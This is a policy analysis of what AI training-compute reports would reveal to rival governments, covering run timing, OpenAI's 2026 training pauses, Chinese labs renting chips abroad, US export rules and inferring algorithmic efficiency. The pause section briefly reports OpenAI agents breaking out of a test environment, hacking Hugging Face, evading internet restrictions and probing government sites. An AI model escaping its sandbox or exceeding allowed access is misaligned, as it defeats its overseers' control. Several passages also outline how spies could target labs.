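Suppose an American lab gives notice on April 15 that it will start a 90-day run on October 1. The run ends on December 30, and the lab reports it on January 15. A rival government that reads the April notice has five and a half months before training starts and eight and a half before it ends. A rival that reads only the January report can no longer affect the run. It would still have five and a half months before the model's release if the lab waited as long after training as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but only two weeks if the lab waited a month.

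The extra time matters because several responses are slow. A rival lab could release its own model sooner by cutting testing short, or reserve more chips for its next run. An intelligence service could recruit someone at the lab training the model, or break into its network, before the new weights exist, and be ready to copy them when training ends. Sabotage also takes preparation, and a large run makes a good target because it ties up thousands of chips for months. The public evidence doesn't show how much a few months' notice would help any of these operations succeed. But notice at least makes them possible, and six months is nearly as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

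A rival would, however, trust a plan less than a report on a finished run. A lab can change its mind, and a government that wanted to mislead a rival could announce a run and later cancel it, and no one could prove it had lied.

Checking a cap on training compute doesn't require much advance notice. Inspectors may need time before a run to install equipment or arrange access, but a few weeks could be enough. An agreement could therefore drop the six-month forecast, which is the most useful part for a rival, and keep the records that show whether a lab stayed under the cap.

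### OpenAI's pauses

Other governments can't check a promise to stop training unless someone can see whether the runs stopped. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training continued, but it gave no start or end dates for the pause, no sites and no compute figures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) accordingly described a pause in "some aspects" of training.

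The second pause, which OpenAI announced on September 25, followed an incident that month in which an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 but that OpenAI didn't disclose this until October 23.

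| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | After the July incident; exact dates undisclosed | August 18 |
| Restart of the large run | August 28 | September 1 |
| Second pause | September 20 or 25 | September 25 |
| Restart after the second pause | October 1 | October 23 |

Accounts differ on when the second pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which puts the start on September 20. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to September 25, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. OpenAI may have stopped one run first and the rest five days later, in which case the wider pause lasted six days.

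OpenAI's delay in announcing the restart would matter more under an agreement. For 22 days, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought that training was still on hold. If a Chinese lab had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, it would have waited three weeks longer than it had to.

A provider's report could have supplied the missing times and shown how many chips stopped and how many moved to other work. It could not have confirmed that the first pause applied to models "intended for deployment", because a provider can't see what a lab intends to do with a model. The provider might also struggle to tell reinforcement learning from ordinary use, since both involve generating a lot of text. OpenAI made the boundary of the pause harder to draw by reviewing its paused workloads one at a time and letting some resume before others. To verify a pause, governments would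 have to define it by what a provider records, for example as no jobs above a certain size running on a named cluster.

They would also need reports more often than once a quarter. Under the September 2024 draft, OpenAI's notices would have been due on July 15 and October 15, and both pauses appear to have begun and ended between those dates. The Commerce Department could have asked about them afterward, but by then OpenAI would already have announced the first one. Weekly reports would be frequent enough to show a two-week pause, but they would also give a rival a nearly current picture of the lab's work.

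A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Beijing had the public statements and any intelligence its spies could gather. A provider's report to the Commerce Department would have given American officials a way to check OpenAI's account, but it would not have made China more confident in the pause unless Washington shared it.

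### What power use and public statements already show

From outside, the most obvious sign that training has stopped is a drop in electricity use. If a data center's power draw falls almost to zero, its chips are idle. But power use can stay high during a pause, because the lab can use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. OpenAI acknowledged that its summer pause did not halt all research, so its data centers may have used nearly as much power as before. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use when a state is trying to hide it, though temporary access to the code could make this feasible.

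One proposal is for a data center to keep a register of its chips' work and let inspectors check it, to show that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden run. Suppose an 11-day pause banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a lab's data center had 100,000 H100s. The chips would provide 26.4 million chip-hours in that time, and a run of that size would take about 8 million at 35% utilization and 16-bit precision. The lab would therefore have to account for about 70% of its chip-hours, or about 85% if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the chips' speed. If the lab could spread a run over several data centers, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

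Labs' own statements reveal more about timing than power use does. Within two weeks, OpenAI told the public that it had planned a very large reinforcement learning run and was holding it back, and it gave the date it restarted the run. Beijing would have learned little more from a government report with the same dates. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and it said nothing about the October restart for three weeks.

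The public sees only the leaks that reach the press, so it is hard to judge how much leaks add to what rivals know. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for verification, since staff can confirm or contradict many kinds of claim. A spy could ask the same employees the same questions, and a date is much easier to pass on than a file of model weights. A rival with a source inside a lab would therefore learn little from a record of when a run began or stopped. Advance notice of a planned run might still help it, because fewer people are likely to know about a run that is six months away.

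## What reports reveal about customers

A report that names the customer, its owners, its means of payment and the data center would give a rival government information that satellite photographs can't. The size and dates of a training run don't show who carried it out. If a lab trains in its own data center, a rival can usually identify it by finding out who owns the building. If the lab rents, only it and its compute provider may know.

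Chinese labs are the best case to study, because they rent large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries, and journalists and US officials have tried hard to find out who is renting what.

### Chinese labs' chips abroad

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes several of these arrangements. In December 2025, Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 B200 chips, which US rules barred from export to China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tan cites. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much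 of the region's new capacity will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nine times the EU's threshold. INF Tech's chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^25. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too small to train new ones. Tan is probably right about the largest American models, but INF Tech's chips could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about three weeks.

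Like satellite images, these accounts show how many chips are available but not how anyone uses them. A training-run report would add information about that use, but much less about the customer's identity, which the press has already published.

### From a name to a target

Analysts often start with a customer's name, but the name may not show who owns the customer. Suppose that three companies, registered in Singapore, Tokyo and Hong Kong, each rent 5,000 B200s. An analyst who has only their names would see three medium-sized customers. If the report also lists the same Chinese company as the ultimate owner of all three, the analyst can treat them as one customer with 15,000 chips.

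Tan notes that customers can hide their ownership behind shell companies, mask their internet addresses with virtual private networks, and spread a large training run over several clusters. But each method obscures only some of the records. Three shell companies with different owners on paper may still pay from one bank account or log in from one office. Customers would therefore find it much harder to hide from a file that combined ownership, payment and login records, like the one in the January 2024 draft on foreign cloud customers, than from a list of names.

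The same file would help a rival notice a new competitor. The analyst would compare the customers with a list of known labs and look at any unfamiliar customer that has rented thousands of chips. INF Tech would have stood out this way. Some unfamiliar customers would be resellers and others companies running scientific simulations, so the analyst would have to check each one. A customer that rents the newest chips for several months in one block is more likely to be training a model than one whose use rises and falls with the working day. Since a new lab has no earlier products for a rival to study, a report on its first large run would be more useful than a report on Tencent's tenth large run.

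Government and military work is harder to recognize. According to Tan, at least 11 entities linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. If a customer were a military research institute, its name alone would identify the work as military. A private company's name reveals much less, because the company can use the same chips for a shopping assistant and a defense contract. An analyst would have to guess the purpose of the company's run without a better clue, such as payment by a ministry or the use of a data center that the provider reserves for classified work.

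Reports from several providers would also show how much a lab depends on each of them. Suppose a lab uses 100 million chip-hours a year and gets 70 million of them from one Japanese company. If that company stopped serving it, the same work would take more than three times as long on the remaining 30 million chip-hours a year. A government that knows this can pressure the provider instead of the lab. Washington is unusually well placed to do so because providers outside China also depend on American chips.

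Different customer fields would serve different operations against the lab:

- For sanctions, a government mainly needs the names of the lab, its parent and its subsidiaries, since a measure that misses a subsidiary leaves the lab an easy way around it.
- A recruiter would want the names and telephone numbers of the people who manage the contract, including the provider's staff, who may be less wary of foreign intelligence services than the lab's researchers.
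- An intruder would want the provider's name and the addresses from which the lab logs in. A small provider may have weaker security than the lab itself.

### Location as targeting information

The location of a large data center is rarely secret, as Epoch AI's satellite work shows, but a report could reveal a lot by linking the address to a lab and a date. Epoch AI could only speculate that Google DeepMind uses the site in Omaha. If a report stated that a particular lab would train there from March to June, a rival would learn which of the many known buildings would hold the new weights, and when.

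If a report revealed where a training run was taking place, a rival's intelligence service could concentrate on that building's employees, contractors and network connections. The harm would be greatest in a military crisis, when the two governments trusted each other least and the report would show which power lines or cooling equipment to attack to stop the run. There is no public evidence that any state has used reports in this way, and a well-informed rival may already know where the leading labs train their models.

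A report need only give the location as "Japan" to show whose export rules apply. "Osaka" would narrow the search to a few buildings, and a street address would identify the exact one.

### The November 2026 export rule

For years, US law let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller's records therefore showed who had bought the chips but not necessarily who was using them. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

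The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, applies based on who the customer is rather than who buys the chips. It covers customers outside China if their ultimate parent is in China. A B200 counts for about 36,000 units of processing performance, so about 330 of them reach the rule's threshold of 12 million. INF Tech's chips total about seven times the threshold and Tencent's 45 times.

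BIS pools the capacity of data centers that work together, so a customer can't stay under the limit by renting 300 chips at each of several sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company. A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies has until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license. BIS did not define "significant volume," but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it probably includes anything above 12 million units.

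Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes what these reports contain.

The rule does carry customer-reporting conditions, then, but they apply only in particular circumstances.

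| Record | When the rule requires it | What it contains about customers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report to BIS | Chips go to a US-owned recipient in one of the five countries | The parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, number and power of the chips |
| Filing for the recommender exception | A data center serves a Chinese company only for ranking products or content | The customer, the computing power it gets and the checks on it |
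| Customer-check records | A supplier ships chips to a foreign data center | Whether Chinese companies own or control any of the data center's customers |
| License application | A data center gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units | Probably the customer's identity, since BIS judges each case separately |

None of these records shows what a customer trained or when. The monthly report also reveals less about Chinese labs than it appears to, because it mainly covers American companies' overseas sites. National Law Review's summary does not make clear whether a company that only rents the chips counts as an "additional end user".

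Customer checks and license applications are more likely to expose Chinese labs. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, so the supplier has a strong reason to insist on getting that information. If Tencent's contract is still running, its Japanese provider would have to apply for a license to continue it. The application would presumably have to name Tencent, which would give the Commerce Department a record of a private agreement between the two companies.

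The customer's share of a site's computing power also matters. In the rule's preamble, BIS maintains that an older control already required a license to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company that was a data center's main remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But in May Tan had called the rentals "perfectly legal", and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the earlier law on indirect access as "less settled". On BIS's reading, a record showing that a Chinese customer used 60% of a foreign site's computing power could be evidence against the supplier.

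The new rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate computing power provided as a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted that authority explicitly, but Congress has not passed it. If a court struck down this part of the rule, suppliers would have less reason to collect the names.

### An unequal exposure

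A Chinese lab that rents AI chips abroad leaves records with several parties that answer to other governments. The provider has the contract and payment details. The host government may also want information. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The American supplier now has to ask about the provider's customers, and BIS can demand that information from the supplier.

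Renting inside the United States would expose the lab even more. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence on foreigners outside the country from American cloud providers. Providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but Tan points out that they are technically able to. He thinks this is the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries. He is inferring their motives, and he acknowledges that information about Chinese rentals in the United States is limited.

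An American lab that trains on Microsoft's or Amazon's chips in Texas leaves the same kinds of records, but with an American company under American law. China doesn't supply the chips, so it can't make customer information a condition of their sale. Labs and providers announce their big partnerships, so Beijing knows the outlines of many of these relationships. But it would need a spy, a stolen file or an informed guess to find out which lab is using which building in a given month.

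If the US and Chinese governments exchanged customer records, they would start out knowing different things. The US would gain little from a report that Tencent was renting chips in Japan, but more from a report of a training run on Chinese-made chips in Inner Mongolia. China would gain less from the names of American labs than from seeing how each lab divides its work among providers and sites.

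Washington's advantage depends on Chinese labs continuing to rent abroad, and the export rule gives them a reason to stop. Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal. If BIS refuses the licenses, some of these companies will probably move their work to data centers in China, where American officials have no power to demand records. Others could rent in the United States, since the rule covers chips sent to foreign countries. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. The intelligence lost when companies move their work to China might be worth less than the delay to Chinese labs, but Tan considers the value of that intelligence an open question.

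### Why removing names may fail

The simplest way to protect customers is to leave out their names, which works well for small runs. Thousands of companies could afford the $5.6 million that DeepSeek estimated for V3, so knowing the cost of such a run would barely help identify the customer. Running 15,000 B200s for 90 days would cost about $130 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Very few AI developers could pay that, so the customer would be easier to identify even without a name.

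BIS estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. Four yes-or-no facts can distinguish 16 possibilities, so in principle they are enough to identify an unnamed customer among 15 companies. A report that gives the country, provider, chip type and dates could easily supply four such facts.

In practice, an analyst would deal in probabilities. Suppose that five Chinese companies could have paid for an unnamed run, and that each is equally likely at first. The report places the run in Japan. Because of the contract there, the analyst thinks that a large Tencent run would have a 50% chance of taking place in Japan, against 5% for each of the other four. The probability that the customer is Tencent becomes:

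0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.05) ≈ 71%

Now suppose the report also states that the chips were B200s. If Tencent would certainly use B200s in Japan, and each of the others would do so only one time in five, the probability rises again:

0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 93%

The percentages are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. A public contract makes one company far more likely than the rest, and each extra field makes the gap larger. A government that imposed sanctions based on this estimate would still have a 7% chance, or about one in 14, of punishing the wrong company, whereas a report that named the customer would remove that risk.

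Dates can quickly identify a customer. OpenAI announced that it had restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28. If an anonymous report showed a very large job restarting on that day in an American data center, most readers would know the job was OpenAI's. Readers can also identify a customer after a model's release, by matching the report to the amount of compute that the developer publishes or outsiders estimate.

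If a permanent code, such as "Customer 7", replaces the customer's name, a reader who matches one of Customer 7's runs to OpenAI will know that every other report with that code also describes an OpenAI run, including runs the company never mentioned in public.

Removing the location and the provider would protect a large customer better than removing its name. Without Japan and the B200s, the analyst in the example above would be back at 20%. But inspectors need to know where a run took place, so the two governments couldn't drop the location from every copy of the report.

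### What a compliance check needs

The customer data an agreement needs depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits a country's total training compute, negotiators mainly have to decide which country each run belongs to. Under a rule based on territory, Tencent's training in Japan would count toward Japan's total, and a Chinese lab could get around China's limit by renting compute abroad. If Japan had not joined the agreement, the run might not count at all. Negotiators could instead assign each run to the country of the customer's ultimate parent, the test BIS uses. They would also need a rule for companies that train models for others. Otherwise, a lab could avoid its country's limit by hiring a foreign contractor to do its training.

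If single runs were capped at 10^26 FLOP, a lab could evade the cap by dividing a run of 3 × 10^26 into four parts and having four subsidiaries report one each. To catch this, whoever checks the reports has to know that the four customers have the same parent and that their jobs contributed to the same model. Reports could reveal the shared parent without naming it if all of its companies used the same code. Linking the jobs to one model would require technical evidence from the runs.

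The routine report to the rival government could contain a code for the customer, the country of its ultimate parent and the operations counted against the limit. It wouldn't need to include site addresses or ownership records. Inspectors would need the exact address of any site they had to visit, and access to ownership records to confirm that a code belonged to the right parent.

Reports could leave out payment details, except in an investigation of a suspected shell company. They could also leave out email addresses, telephone numbers, login records, contract prices and the names of individual managers. These fields add almost nothing to a check on training compute, and they are the most useful ones to a recruiter or a hacker. Leaving them out would protect even the largest labs, whose names a rival could probably work out anyway.

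The customer code should stay the same throughout a training run, so that a lab can't avoid the limit by splitting the run between two reporting periods. Using a new code for each run would prevent someone who identifies the lab once from learning its whole history.

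## What reports reveal about algorithmic progress

Once a lab releases a model, a rival can test it. If the rival also knows how much compute the lab used to train it, the rival can estimate the lab's algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of training compute compared with a reference method. Labs have good reason to keep this private, because a lab that is twice as efficient as its competitors can build the same model with half the compute, or a better model with the same compute.

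### Dividing expected compute by reported compute

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, so analysts have to infer it from a residual, the part of a model's performance that its training compute doesn't explain. They first test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. They then estimate how much compute a well-understood method would need to reach the same scores, and divide that by the compute in the lab's report:

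efficiency advantage = compute the reference method would need ÷ compute the lab reported

Suppose a new American model performs as well as a reference model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Analysts in Beijing estimate from outside evidence that the lab used between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so its training could be anywhere from half to five times as efficient as the reference model's. If the lab reports using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the analysts can calculate that its training was twice as efficient.

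That answer depends on the accuracy of the reference estimate. If the estimate of 10^26 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer is much less certain.

| What the analysts know about the lab's compute | Advantage, if the reference is exact | Advantage, if the reference may be off by a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates only | 0.5 to 5 | 0.17 to 15 |
| A reported band of 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 to 3.3 | 0.33 to 10 |
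| A reported total of 5 × 10^25 | 2 | 0.67 to 6 |

If the analysts spread their beliefs evenly on a logarithmic scale and the reference is exact, the reported total raises the chance that the lab is more efficient than the reference from 70% to 100%. With the threefold error in the reference, the same total raises the chance only from 68% to 82%, and the band would raise it to 77%. An exact figure is therefore not much better than a band for judging efficiency, unless the analysts have a very good reference.

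### Where the error in the reference comes from

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the arithmetic that an analyst would need. Their paper, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with the problem that labs test their models on different benchmarks and that new benchmarks quickly become too easy. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them to a single scale:

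score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this capability scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year.

A second equation connects capability to training compute, F:

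C = k × ln(F) + b

Here b is the quality of the method, and k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same method. To raise capability by ΔC without improving the method, a developer has to multiply its compute by e^(ΔC/k).

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues could measure it in only three families of models, all from Meta, and got 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If an analyst's reference model is one year behind the frontier, or 0.55 units, the reference method would need 16 times as much compute to catch up if k is 0.20, and 98 times as much if k is 0.12. That is a sixfold difference from k alone, or a factor of about 2.5 either side of the middle, so the threefold error in the example above is not especially pessimistic.

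The equation also holds only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. According to results quoted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though no experiment in the study went above 10^18. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A rival that calibrated its reference on small runs could therefore be badly wrong about a frontier model.

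Comparing the model with a reference of nearly the same capability avoids much of this error. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5 is only 0.14 ahead on their scale, so the choice of k has little effect, and its advantage over Grok 4 comes out between 10 and 16.

Reports on several labs are therefore more useful together than separately, because each lab's model can be a reference for the others. Unlike outside researchers, the Chinese government can also ask a Chinese lab exactly how much compute a model took, and use that model as a reference for an American one that performs about as well.

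### How quickly the reference goes out of date

Developers everywhere are getting more efficient, so an analyst also has to account for the age of the method a new model is compared with. If the model is twice as efficient as one built with a method from six months earlier, its developer may be ahead of the field or may only have kept up.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, but their results range from no improvement to a factor of 50. They also tried a more direct method, looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. This gave factors from two to 400 a year, with a median of about ten. They trust this method less because it depends on a handful of models. For instance, treating GPT-5's fivefold reduction in compute over Grok 4 as one month of progress would imply a yearly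 gain of 5^12, or a factor of 244 million.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post takes a series of scores on a combined index of benchmarks and, for each score, tracks the successive models that reached it with the least compute. In the full version, the estimated rates of progress range from two to about 30,000 times a year, depending on the score. The median is 16, and an average using the author's own weights is nearly 60.

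Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for poor methods with a lot of compute. When MIRI's author removed both, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the result is too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. But he agrees that the usual figure from older work on pre-training, a threefold improvement per year, is too low for this kind of progress.

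MIRI measured catch-up, or how fast others can reproduce a capability with less compute after someone has reached it. This could be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that estimates that agree may still measure different things. It looks at three that imply compute requirements halve every six to eight months, but two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model.

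Two broader assessments also disagree. An Epoch AI survey found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its author's guess is ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year, giving the most weight to the compute needed to run models. The last column of the table applies each central estimate to a lab that appears twice as efficient as a six-month-old reference. A result below 1 means the lab has fallen behind the field.

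| Source | Central estimate per year | Range | Lab's advantage after allowing for six months of general progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1–50× | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 2–50× | 0.6 |
| MIRI, author's overall view | 20× | 2–200× | 0.4 |

Estimates of the annual rate of algorithmic progress differ so much that analysts who know exactly how much compute a lab used could still judge it to be either ahead of its rivals or behind them.

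### What the residual picks up besides algorithms

An accurate residual still wouldn't measure algorithms alone. It includes everything that improves a model's scores without adding to the compute in the report.

Distillation can make a developer look much more efficient than it is. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. An analyst who saw only the student's compute would think its developer was over 30 times as efficient as the teacher's.

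Distillation could also reverse the result of the earlier example. If the lab that reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP had first trained a teacher with 1.5 × 10^26, the two runs together would have used 2 × 10^26, and the lab's advantage would fall from 2 to 0.5. The reported figure is relevant to a rival that has a teacher of its own, and the total to one that would have to start from nothing.

A rival that knew the two runs were connected could find the lab's own teacher in an earlier report, but not a teacher that another company had trained. American officials would have this problem with reports from China. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, notes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of using American models' outputs to train copies. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026)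 describes how the three companies share information to detect such attempts. If the accusations are right, a low compute figure for a Chinese model is partly due to the compute American companies used to train the teacher. The American companies' own access logs would probably be better evidence of this than a training report.

How much distillation distorts the overall trend is less clear. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, and including them lowered the annual gain from about sixfold to fivefold. But they acknowledge that labs often don't disclose distillation, so both samples probably contained some distilled models. They suspect, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

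Better data has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that, and Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from data. Labs now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialist companies for more. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A good dataset and a clever algorithm look the same in the residual, but a rival could respond to a good dataset by hiring the same suppliers.

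### GPT-5 and the shift to reinforcement learning

A compute figure can mislead when a lab changes how it trains, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it performed better. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by putting extra compute into post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, than into pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a lab cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its rough illustration, a lab could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match what had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

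A foreign analyst with accurate totals for both models could have made two opposite mistakes. One would be to conclude from the lower total that OpenAI was short of chips or money, when its spending on compute for research and training was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A report on a single final run would omit both the experiments and the rise in spending.

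The other mistake would be to read the residual as a huge breakthrough that OpenAI could apply to models of any size. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. With their average k of 0.168, GPT-4.5's method would need 28 times as much compute to close that gap, so GPT-5 would appear to be more than 28 times as efficient. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't yet apply the breakthrough to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and that this is one reason it chose a smaller one. Post-training the larger model would have taken more experiments, time and data than the company had.

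Separate totals for pre-training and reinforcement learning would have prevented much of the confusion. They would also have shown a rival where OpenAI had found its gains, and therefore some of its method.

Part of GPT-5's improvement comes from computation after training. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually score higher when they generate more. A commenter on MIRI's post noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. A report would list the same training compute in both cases. A rival therefore has to test the model and the reference with similar amounts of computation per answer, or it will attribute gains from that computation to the lab's training.

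This method doesn't work for an unreleased model because the rival can't test it. A report might show how much compute Anthropic had used on an internal model, but not how good the model was. Lohn makes a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try when he testified in April 2026. He argued that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. A rival that had both the compute figure and test results like those in BIS's 2024 draft could judge a lab's efficiency before the lab released the model.

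### One efficient model or an efficient lab

A rival usually cares more about whether the lab can repeat a result than about a single model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applied a version of the residual method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on benchmark scores, and attributed the remainder to the individual model.

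Some developers used compute far more efficiently than others. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. These figures reflect good data and teacher models as well as algorithms, and Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. DeepSeek's figure is surprisingly low given its reputation for efficiency.

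The differences between models from the same developer were nearly as large. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If a report makes a model look twice as efficient as expected, the developer may have better methods than its competitors, or that one model may have turned out unusually well. A rival would need reports on several of the developer's models to tell which.

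Efficiency also mattered less for the best models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied. But in August 2025, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5, the top model in their final period, with less compute. Their result may not hold for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

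### What it is worth to know that a lab is ahead

A rival would learn from even a perfect residual only that a lab has an advantage. It would still have to get the code, the data and the engineers' experience from a thick use declaration, a spy or its own research.

The number could still help an intelligence service decide where to look. Suppose two labs have released equally good models, and the service can try to infiltrate only one of them, with a 20% chance of success. The more efficient lab's methods are worth 10 units to the service and the other lab's are worth 2. If it chooses at random, the methods it targets are worth 6 units on average, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units. If compute reports identify the more efficient lab, the expected gain rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the reports are worth 0.8 units. If distillation and the other complications mean that the reports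 identify the right lab only 80% of the time, they are worth 0.48 units.

That value would be even lower because the service can already read the labs' papers, follow which researchers they hire and compare the prices they charge. It may want to infiltrate every leading lab anyway, in which case the reports would only affect how it divides its effort.

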